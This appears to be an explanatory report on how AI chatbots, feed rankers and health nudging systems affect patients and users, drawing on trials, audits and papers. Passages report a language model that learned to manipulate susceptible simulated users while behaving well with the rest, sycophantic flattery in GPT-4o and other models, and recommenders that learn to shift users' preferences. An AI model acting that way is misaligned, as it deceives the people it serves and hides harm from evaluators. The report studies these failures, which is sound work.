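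The trial ran in a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, from 2 June to 3 July 2025. Patients there book directly with specialists and get about nine minutes each. Many in the trial were farmers, who probably had little experience of AI. The team first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" one. It then randomised each online booking with an exposed doctor, so that half the patients received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Comparing these patients with the exposed doctors' other patients isolates the effect of offering the chatbot, while comparing patients without a link across the two groups of doctors shows whether the exposed doctors began treating everyone differently. 11,666 visits to exposed doctors and 6,010 to unexposed doctors went ahead.

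Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. Patients mentioned general medication in 11% of exchanges and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies. It included cautions in 70% of its mentions of general medication, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time.

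The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Before the chatbot had any effect, nearly nine in ten visits led to a prescription and just over a fifth included a test.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot (percentage points) | Estimated effect among those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription (average 87%) | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
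| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test (average 23%) | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The right-hand column is roughly the middle one divided by the 17% take-up. This calculation assumes that the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it. The resulting estimates apply only to the kind of patients who accept such an offer, who were more often young, male and employed.

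Spending on medicines fell slightly, spending on tests may have risen, and the total did not change detectably. The shifts in prescribing and testing were larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found no effect on the same doctors' other patients and no lasting change in the doctors' habits after the trial. Three to six months later, visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

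In a survey, 84.5% of patients with access said they would fully follow their doctor's advice, compared with 90% of those without it. Among patients with access, 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others. Only 13% of patients replied, and the difference in satisfaction could be due to chance. Hospital records show no clear change in how many patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Exposed doctors tended to report clearer symptom descriptions and smoother conversations than unexposed doctors.

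Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's leaning toward tests over medicines to legal liability. If a chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, its developer may face a lawsuit. An unnecessary blood test carries much less legal risk, and the patient or the health system pays for it. At the time, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour included the aim of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The team also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models from five developers. The models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and medicines in 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that the models would not differ this much if their caution simply reflected the medical evidence.

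The trial is strong evidence that this chatbot changed care, but much weaker evidence about why it gave the advice it did. The team randomised access but not the guardrails, so every patient with a link got the same cautious chatbot. A conscientious doctor who was messaging strangers and couldn't examine them would probably also warn them about antibiotics and suggest a test. The differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter, but those choices include training data and style as well as legal caution. Some of the variation also comes from the scoring. GPT-4o's figure was high partly because the classifier counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as clean recommendations. Giving a second group of patients the same model with different guardrails would have tested the liability explanation directly.

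The researchers also decline to say whether patients benefited. Overprescribing is well documented in China, and antibiotics and traditional medicine are two of the categories that worry policymakers most, so fewer prescriptions may well mean better care. But patients may have missed some prescriptions they needed, and some of the extra tests may have been wasteful. The only result close to a health outcome is the fall in return visits, which could mean that patients recovered or that they saw less reason to come back. The hospital's ordinary care is also an imperfect baseline, because Chinese hospitals' revenue depends heavily on the volume of services. The chatbot's bias may have partly offset the hospital's. If so, that helped patients, even if the developer's legal worries shaped the chatbot's advice.

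### When the record has gaps

The 2019 algorithm treated care that patients never received as a sign of low need. A health assistant can make a similar mistake by treating a gap in a record as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose the 58-year-old from earlier takes supermarket ibuprofen for her knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but none of her linked records show that she takes it. When she asks why her blood pressure has gone up, the assistant suggests eating less salt, which is sensible advice but misses the cause. She is unlikely to notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that patients can detect a factual error when something contradicts it, but have no such signal when information is missing.

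In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, a physician at Houston Methodist Hospital, describes having patients who received a different diagnosis from an AI tool after forgetting to give it their full list of medicines.

The evidence suggests that linking records helps with this. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Google researchers Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one of Google's own models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 2,257 health questions matched with real, anonymised records. The model answered with no record, with a summary of conditions and medicines, or with full clinical notes. Clinicians who could see the whole record rated a subset of 95 for helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Ratings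 for safety and accuracy were already high and did not differ significantly.

Missing information still caused errors. In one case, the model was asked about mammogram results that were missing from the summary, and it invented some. With the full notes, it correctly identified the results as missing. But answers based on full notes more often confused the timing of events, for example by treating discontinued drugs as current. Automated raters flagged timing errors in 5.7% of these answers, compared with 2.8% of those based on the summary. A record can also lead a model to overlook other possible causes of a symptom. When asked how to treat red skin, the model considered only causes suggested by the patient's history and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor.

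In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 health conversations, cut the second half of the user's last message, and gave what remained to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A safe reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. In a sample of 50 replies, a panel of AI judges found that 24% gave a confident answer anyway, while two independent clinicians put the figure at 48% and 30%. The cuts were crude, and many of the shortened messages were still answerable. When the cuts had removed clinical facts, the clinicians' figures were slightly higher, at 54% and 32%. The same models did well on medical exam questions, so Afrasyab attributes the failures to poor judgement of certainty rather than a lack of knowledge.

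An assistant can sound confident even when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they judged less urgent than they were. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even though those messages contained all the necessary facts. Some newer models do better. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on triage conversations built from health records, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency.

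Assistants could also ask for missing information, but some tests forbid it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from early 2026, reports that the product rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test for making the product choose one of four letters and banning clarifying questions. The criticism is fair, so the 52% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

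Ordinary use has its own problems, however. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Users gave incomplete information, the models misinterpreted some of what they did say, and users did not always follow good recommendations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five were rated high-risk, for faults such as unsafe doses and missing warnings. The conversations date back to December 2022, so some involved much weaker models than today's, and a high-risk rating does not mean anyone was harmed.

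Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that when he reported dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, ChatGPT-4o advised him to stay in a recliner and avoid too much movement. It also alleges that in July 2025 the chatbot told him the tenderness in his groin was nothing dangerous, hours before a blockage in his lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's response that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. These are one side's allegations, and they concern an earlier product. Winters uploaded his own X-rays and laboratory results months before ChatGPT Health and its linked records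 existed. If the account is accurate, the chatbot steered him away from medical care, whereas the one in Sichuan encouraged patients to have tests. The complaint blames the pursuit of engagement and alleges that disclaimers became rarer as his conversations grew longer.

### If every target is a proxy

A defender of the cost algorithm could fairly reply that every target is a proxy, including the ones that replaced it. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so it misses conditions in people who can't get to a doctor. The newer targets therefore probably still understate the needs of some of the same patients. Doctors work from imperfect signs too, and they couldn't practise medicine if they refused to use any measure with errors.

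Some errors do much more damage than others. A random error might deny one patient a place this year and someone else a place next year, but the error in the cost algorithm repeatedly disadvantaged the same group. It mattered most near the cut-off, where a small difference in score decided who got a nurse. Some mistakes are also harder to undo. An overlooked clot can kill, while a needless blood test usually takes up a morning and some money.

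It also matters who can spot and correct an error. The patients in the 2019 study had no obvious way to challenge their scores, and their doctors barely changed the outcome. The manufacturer could remove most of the bias by changing the target, but only after outsiders with unusually good data had found the problem. In Sichuan, the chatbot's advice had to go through a doctor before it could lead to a prescription. The 58-year-old at home may be the only person who knows about the ibuprofen, and she doesn't know it matters. If the assistant asks what else she takes before it answers, she can prevent a mistake that she wouldn't have recognized.

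An error will be corrected only if the people who can correct it also want to. In 2019, the manufacturer cooperated once it had seen the figures. But a company that sells drug advertising, or an insurer whose software helps decide which treatments to cover, may make money from the error and so have good reason not to fix it.

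## Do web recommendations give people what they would choose on reflection?

The evidence so far suggests that web recommendations only partly match what people would choose on reflection. In an audit of Twitter (now X), users rated the posts its algorithm chose only slightly higher than the latest posts from accounts they followed, and they rated the political posts it chose lower. Most of the field evidence comes from that platform and concerns politics. Researchers know much less about recommended videos on blood pressure or dieting.

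### How a feed gets its order

Feed-ranking software gathers candidate posts, predicts several possible responses to each one, and combines the predictions into a score. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X published the code for its For You feed, including the working weights, on 13 August 2026. X says the candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, reports that each request gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

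For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions, such as the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it or report it. The basic score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one response and each w is the weight the company gives it. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

Suppose three posts compete for the top of the 58-year-old's feed, and only likes and replies count. The probabilities here are invented.

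| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo from a walk | 30% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| A comedy clip | 20% | 3% | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| A claim that blood pressure pills are a scam | 2% | 8% | 0.41 | 0.05 |

With X's weights, the scam claim comes first and the photo last. Cutting the reply weight to 0.5 reverses the order, although neither she nor the posts have changed. She would reply to the claim because it annoys her, but the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. Negative signals, such as reports, can correct this if the model predicts them well. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that she would report the claim subtracts 0.234 from its score, which puts it last.

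According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weights partly compensate for how rare each response is, so they don't directly measure how much X values it. If people like posts ten times as often as they reply, a reply needs ten times the weight of a like to contribute as much to scores on average. The software then adjusts the scores, for example by multiplying those of posts from strangers by 0.75 and lowering those of repeated posts by the same author.

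### When more viewing is worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company that wants only to make its users happy can still fail if it can observe only what they do. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

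Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's wants as her real ones. She watches videos one at a time. Each video is worth v on average to her reflective self until that self has had enough, and watching it means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, her reflective self wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, which the researchers call "moreishness", the video appeals to her impulsive self and she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

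On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). The expected number of videos watched, T, and the expected value of the visit to her, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The second formula applies as long as S is not negative, because otherwise she does not visit. For example, if q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, she wants five videos and gains 1 from each.

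| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

Between the first row and the fourth, her viewing nearly doubles while its value to her falls by four-fifths. When p passes about 0.83, a visit has negative value to her and she stops opening the app. The company sees engagement rise steadily, peak when a visit is worth nothing to her, and then collapse.

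A feed can also be too dull. Suppose more moreish videos are also better, so that v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The best feed for her then has a p of about 0.55. She watches 6.2 videos and gains 6.5, compared with 5 when p is 0. But a company maximising viewing would choose a p of about 0.9, where she watches 14.5 videos and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves the user nearly as well as possible if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. The second condition matters because people can spend longer on something worse even when it isn't moreish, such as a series of instructional videos when a single short video would have been enough. A library of language lessons might meet both conditions, while a feed of short videos late at night probably fails the first.

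A company cannot tell which situation it is in from session lengths alone, but it can learn more by asking a sample of users how they felt after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

The model optimistically assumes that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who opens the app each night expecting to watch five videos, but watches fourteen, might never quit.

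### What users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, whose browsers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the latest posts, in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium).

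| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| User wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| User wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. It did so even though the political posts it chose were ones people said they wanted less than the latest posts. Across all posts, people said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the latest posts, which counts against the idea that a chronological feed would solve the problem.

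The team then re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts using that person's own answers. The new order contained less anger and more happiness, but it was more one-sided. It removed many posts by political opponents, which reduced hostility towards the reader's own side a lot but left hostility towards the opponents about the same. The pool was small and the algorithm had picked half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. A snap answer about a post is also less considered than what someone would say about her evenings at the weekend.

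For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in their feeds. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, while the For You feed tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Over the next 24 hours, the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well. Democrats, on average, replied to posts that slightly conflicted with their values.

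The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. X's heavy weight on replies fits this explanation, but the study did not test the effect of changing that weight. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, the researchers write that the content the algorithm promotes is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. A post can conflict with someone's values and still be worth reading. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that feeds should not "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with".

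### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Experiments are better at showing how a feed affects people than audits of its content are. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative rankings. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension made the changes to Facebook, Reddit and X on their desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and the last showed posts that defied political stereotypes.

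Across the five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. The effect on the main index of polarisation was a tiny 0.027 standard deviations, and the team found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

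The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising use, at least on desktop computers, so a company might be able to change its feed without losing business. But participants reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-defying posts. Stray and colleagues point out that bad news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones users valued. The new rankings were designed to serve a social goal that participants had not chosen, and a feed that is better for a country may not be closer to what each user wants.

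*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter experiment that re-ranked hostile and antidemocratic posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing fewer of these posts narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points, according to Stray and colleagues. The similar results make it fairly credible that ranking has a small effect on political feelings, though neither experiment tested whether people would have chosen the new feed on reflection.

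### Diet and exercise videos

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) compared more than a million videos that TikTok showed to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos, 142% more exercise videos and 4,343% more videos that promoted eating disorders. The last figure is so large partly because the other group saw hardly any such videos. People with eating disorders may have looked for some of this material, so the comparison does not show that TikTok made anyone ill. But TikTok was showing the most dieting videos to people whom such videos could easily harm.

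For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, paused on videos about body image and mental health, and liked them. Eating disorder content appeared within eight minutes. The test shows how fast TikTok's recommendations can respond to a few signals, but not what a typical teenager sees, because the researchers liked every such video they came across.

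Neither audit included a survey of whether users wanted these videos. In a health version of the Twitter study, people would rate the diet and fitness videos in their own feeds, ideally once straight away and again a week later.

### Changing the user, or flattering her

Software that plans ahead can get more clicks by changing a user's tastes, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Suppose the 58-year-old clicks on 30% of comedy clips, however many she sees. At first she clicks on only 20% of alarming health videos, but each one she sees makes her more anxious and raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to 60%. Software that looks one step ahead shows her comedy. Software that plans ten videos ahead predicts 3 clicks from comedy and 4.2 from alarming videos, so it shows her the alarming videos and makes her anxious. Its records would show her growing interest in health,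 but not her anxiety.

Carroll and colleagues showed this earlier in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences changed depending on what they saw, and the recommenders learned to shift those preferences. Penalising shifts outside a range judged safe reduced the problem, but someone had to define the range.

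There is now some evidence that a real feed can change attitudes, though not that it does so to win clicks. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on several issues. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them, and those accounts stay in their feed after they turn the algorithm off.

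A chatbot that learns from users' ratings can similarly get higher ratings by telling users what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. It learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users would have looked fine.

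A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users too much, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured flattery in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet participants rated those answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Developers have since replaced most 2025 models, so the 50% figure may be out of date, but the preference for flattery comes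 from users and will affect any assistant trained on their ratings.

### The platforms' best case

Companies that rank by engagement can say that people find recommendations useful. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites research in which personalised recommendations increased consumption on services including Google News, YouTube and Spotify. With thousands of films to choose from, much of the audience surely benefits from help finding one. But consumption figures do not show whether people were glad they watched a film or regretted it.

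According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer the algorithm by 44% to 38%. A platform could conclude that the people who know its product best like it, but people who dislike the algorithm may also use social media less, or heavy use may change what people like.

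Retention is a better target than clicks, because users tend to quit the feeds they regret most, but users who return next year may still be getting a feed that serves them poorly. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the user quits at a moreishness of 0.9, so a company targeting retention would avoid that level. She returns at both 0 and 0.8, so retention would not separate those two feeds, even though the first is worth five times as much to her. She may also stay on a bad feed because all her friends organise their lives on the platform and leaving would be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that returning proves satisfaction.

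Platforms also argue that what people say they want is unreliable, and it does need to be used with care. People may claim to want more serious news than they would ever read, surveys produce far less data than clicks, and ranking by the Twitter users' own answers would have given them a more one-sided feed. But a company can use a modest number of survey answers to find where engagement is misleading, as it seems to be for political posts, and rank posts by clicks where clicks and answers agree.

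Finally, users can adjust their feeds. X offers a Following feed, and Instagram began testing new ways to steer recommendations in June, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026). This is a good defence only if the controls work, and the best-known test of YouTube's controls, the Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), found that they mostly did not. It used data from 22,722 volunteers to compare what YouTube recommended after users rejected a video with what it recommended to a control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube may have improved its buttons since then, but users in 2022 would have had little reason to suspect that "Not interested" had so little effect.

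Better controls are possible. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave people 19 sliders, one for each basic value, and re-ranked their Twitter feeds to match. Shown two feeds, participants correctly identified the re-ranked one 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several, compared with 50% for guessing. The sliders therefore had a visible effect, but a weaker one when people set several values. Recognising the re-ranked feed doesn't show that people would still prefer it after a month.

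Even if the sliders worked perfectly, the 58-year-old might choose settings at the weekend and later undo them at 11 p.m., and the company would need to know which choice to follow.

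## Do nudges and exercise rewards help the people who receive them?

Paying people to exercise gets them to walk more, by 1,000 steps a day or more in recent trials, but much of the gain disappears once the payments stop. Prompts alone have a much smaller effect. A Singaporean system that sends them to over a million people added about 82 steps a day, which is less than a minute of walking. It is unclear how much either approach improves people's health, because most of these studies measured steps and minutes of exercise, not illness.

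### How NudgeRank picks a message

Singapore's national nudging system runs on NudgeRank, software from the company CueZen. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes how the software chooses messages for users of a health app, who sync their steps and exercise minutes from watches and other trackers.

For the main trial, health programme staff wrote a library of 96 messages, 31 about steps and 65 about moderate to vigorous exercise. Many have gaps for the user's own figures, so one person might read that she averaged 8,356 steps a day last week and is getting close to 10,000. The staff also decide who can receive each message, such as people over 60 who walked fewer than 5,000 steps in the previous week. These rules produce a list of messages that each user could receive.

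To rank the candidates, the software builds a *knowledge graph*, a network that links users, messages and facts about both. If the 58-year-old used the app, links would connect her to her age group, her recent step count and any message she had opened or rated. Each message has links to its goal and its intended audience. If other inactive people in their fifties had opened a message about evening walks, a short chain of links would join her to it. A neural network condenses these connections into one list of numbers for her, e_u, and one for each message, e_i. It predicts her interest in a message as

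ŷ = e_u · e_i

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The messages with the highest totals come first.

The software then removes any message she has rated "not useful" in the past week, along with recent messages, for variety. In Singapore, it sends her at most one message a day. About three times in ten, it replaces its choice with a random candidate so that, like a contextual bandit, it can also learn about messages it ranks low.

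NudgeRank learns from opens and ratings, whereas the system behind the 5 p.m. reminder on the 58-year-old's watch learned from steps. To choose the model's settings, Chiam and colleagues hid a quarter of users' past interactions and checked how many of the model's top three messages led to an open or a rating. The best version scored 6.5%, compared with 4.5% for the best of the simplest models. They theorise that behaviour change starts with opening the message. That is reasonable, but people may open messages that do nothing for them. If users like congratulations more than suggestions to take the stairs, the model will learn to send congratulations. Chiam and colleagues list as future work a version that picks the best next step towards a health goal.

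### Less than a minute a day

Chiam and colleagues tuned the model on opens but judged its success by activity. Over 12 weeks, they compared 84,764 users who received nudges with 84,903 matched users who did not. They report that nudged users took 6.17% more steps (3,088 a day against 2,909) and did 7.61% more exercise (50.6 minutes a week against 47.0).

The paper's appendix shows that these figures describe only the 9% of users who joined the app's physical activity programme alone. The other 91% also joined a nutrition programme and gained much less.

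| Measure and group | Nudged users, before → during | Other users, before → during | Gap during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a day, activity programme only | 3,153 → 3,088 | 3,138 → 2,909 | 179 |
| Steps a day, both programmes | 4,159 → 3,900 | 4,154 → 3,827 | 73 |
| Exercise minutes a week, activity programme only | 40.0 → 50.6 | 39.5 → 47.0 | 3.6 |
| Exercise minutes a week, both programmes | 86.8 → 88.4 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 2.2 |

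Across all participants, the gap was about 82 steps a day. At 100 steps a minute, that is about 50 seconds of walking, and even in the group behind the headline result the gap was less than two minutes. Steps fell in every group, so the nudges slowed a decline. In the larger group, nearly half of the gap in exercise minutes existed before the first message went out.

An average increase this small could come from a few users who walked much more. If one user in twenty walked an extra 1,640 steps a day and nobody else changed, the average increase would also be 82. Those users might be very glad of the messages, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether this happened or everyone walked slightly further.

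The two sides were well matched, with nearly identical age, sex, phone, brand of tracker and starting activity, and with almost 170,000 people, chance probably doesn't explain the gap in steps. But the paper does not make clear whether the nudges were assigned at random or the researchers only matched the two sides afterwards. The app also counts only the steps that reach it. A message might remind someone to put on her tracker or sync it, which would add steps to her record even if she walked no further. All three authors worked for CueZen, and their abstract gives the results of the smaller, more responsive group without saying so. The nudges probably did some good, but an independent team should check how much.

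The design allowed for one message a day, but the system sent 1.12 million, or about 13 per person over 12 weeks. Users opened 13.1% of them, or fewer than two each. If messages worked only when opened, each opened message would have had to produce about 4,000 extra steps. More likely, people read some messages on the lock screen without opening them, or part of the gap in steps has another cause. Chiam and colleagues say that users received the nudges very well, since users rated them "useful" six times as often as "not useful". But users didn't rate 86% of the messages they opened.

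Chiam and colleagues also report that people who opened more messages walked more. Those who opened none averaged 2,491 steps a day, while those who opened three or more averaged 4,445. This difference of nearly 2,000 steps is more than ten times the gap between nudged and other users in the headline group, so the messages can't explain most of it. People who already walk a lot have more reason to look at a fitness app, and people who have stopped wearing their trackers will neither open messages nor record steps.

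### Who is the message from?

Chiam and colleagues write that nudges have to be "perceived to be coming from a human expert". Experts wrote the messages, but software chose which one each user received, so a user would be wrong to think that an adviser had looked at her week and picked the message for her.

The paper reports no test of whether this impression makes nudges more effective, and other research suggests that nudges don't depend on concealment. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a psychology paper, cites evidence that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they know about it. They are more susceptible when they already wanted the option it favours, which is good for users. Knowing about a nudge differs slightly from knowing that a machine chose it, but CueZen could test the effect of that knowledge by labelling half of its messages "chosen automatically". If the labelled messages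 were less effective, the company would know that it had been relying on users' mistaken impression, and its system would fail the test of whether users can see the influence and refuse it.

### The dispute over how well nudges work

The significance levels that Chiam and colleagues report imply that daily step counts had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 between users, so a gain of 82 steps is about 0.02 standard deviations. That looks tiny next to the best-known estimate for nudges in general, which is 0.43 standard deviations. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) reached that average by combining 447 results from 212 publications.

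Critics think that this average is far too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes but not failures. Suppose many teams test a worthless nudge on 100 people each, and only statistically significant successes are published. About one trial in forty will succeed by chance, and the average effect in those trials will be 0.47. With 1,600 people in each trial, it will be only 0.12, because chance differences are smaller in large samples. So when small studies report much bigger effects than large ones, unpublished failures are a likely reason.

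In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied several corrections for publication bias to the same data and gave most weight to those that fitted best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.01 in health. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the overall average was 0.11. They also found that effects varied in every area except finance, so some nudges may well work, and the paper's title overstates its findings.

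*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) reports that 91% of published estimates are positive. The corrections for publication bias assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero means that about as many nudges backfire as work, and that researchers hid most of the backfires. But the data also fit another explanation, that most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. Replication Index estimates that 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

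It also reports that the nudges with positive effects have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But if effects are spread widely around zero, the positive ones will always have a sizeable average, and a provider can't know in advance whether its own message will be one of them.

Trials are better evidence when none of their results can be hidden. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials with 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, or roughly one person in seventy, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

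Nudges may work less well for exercise than for most other behaviour. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues in which nudges had an average effect of 0.45 on environmental behaviour and 0.33 on food choices, but only 0.17 in health, where the true average could be zero. All of these figures are probably too high, since the overall average fell to about zero after one correction for small studies. *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that environmental and food choices are often single decisions, while exercise takes new effort every day. This explanation is plausible, though the differences between areas could be due to chance.

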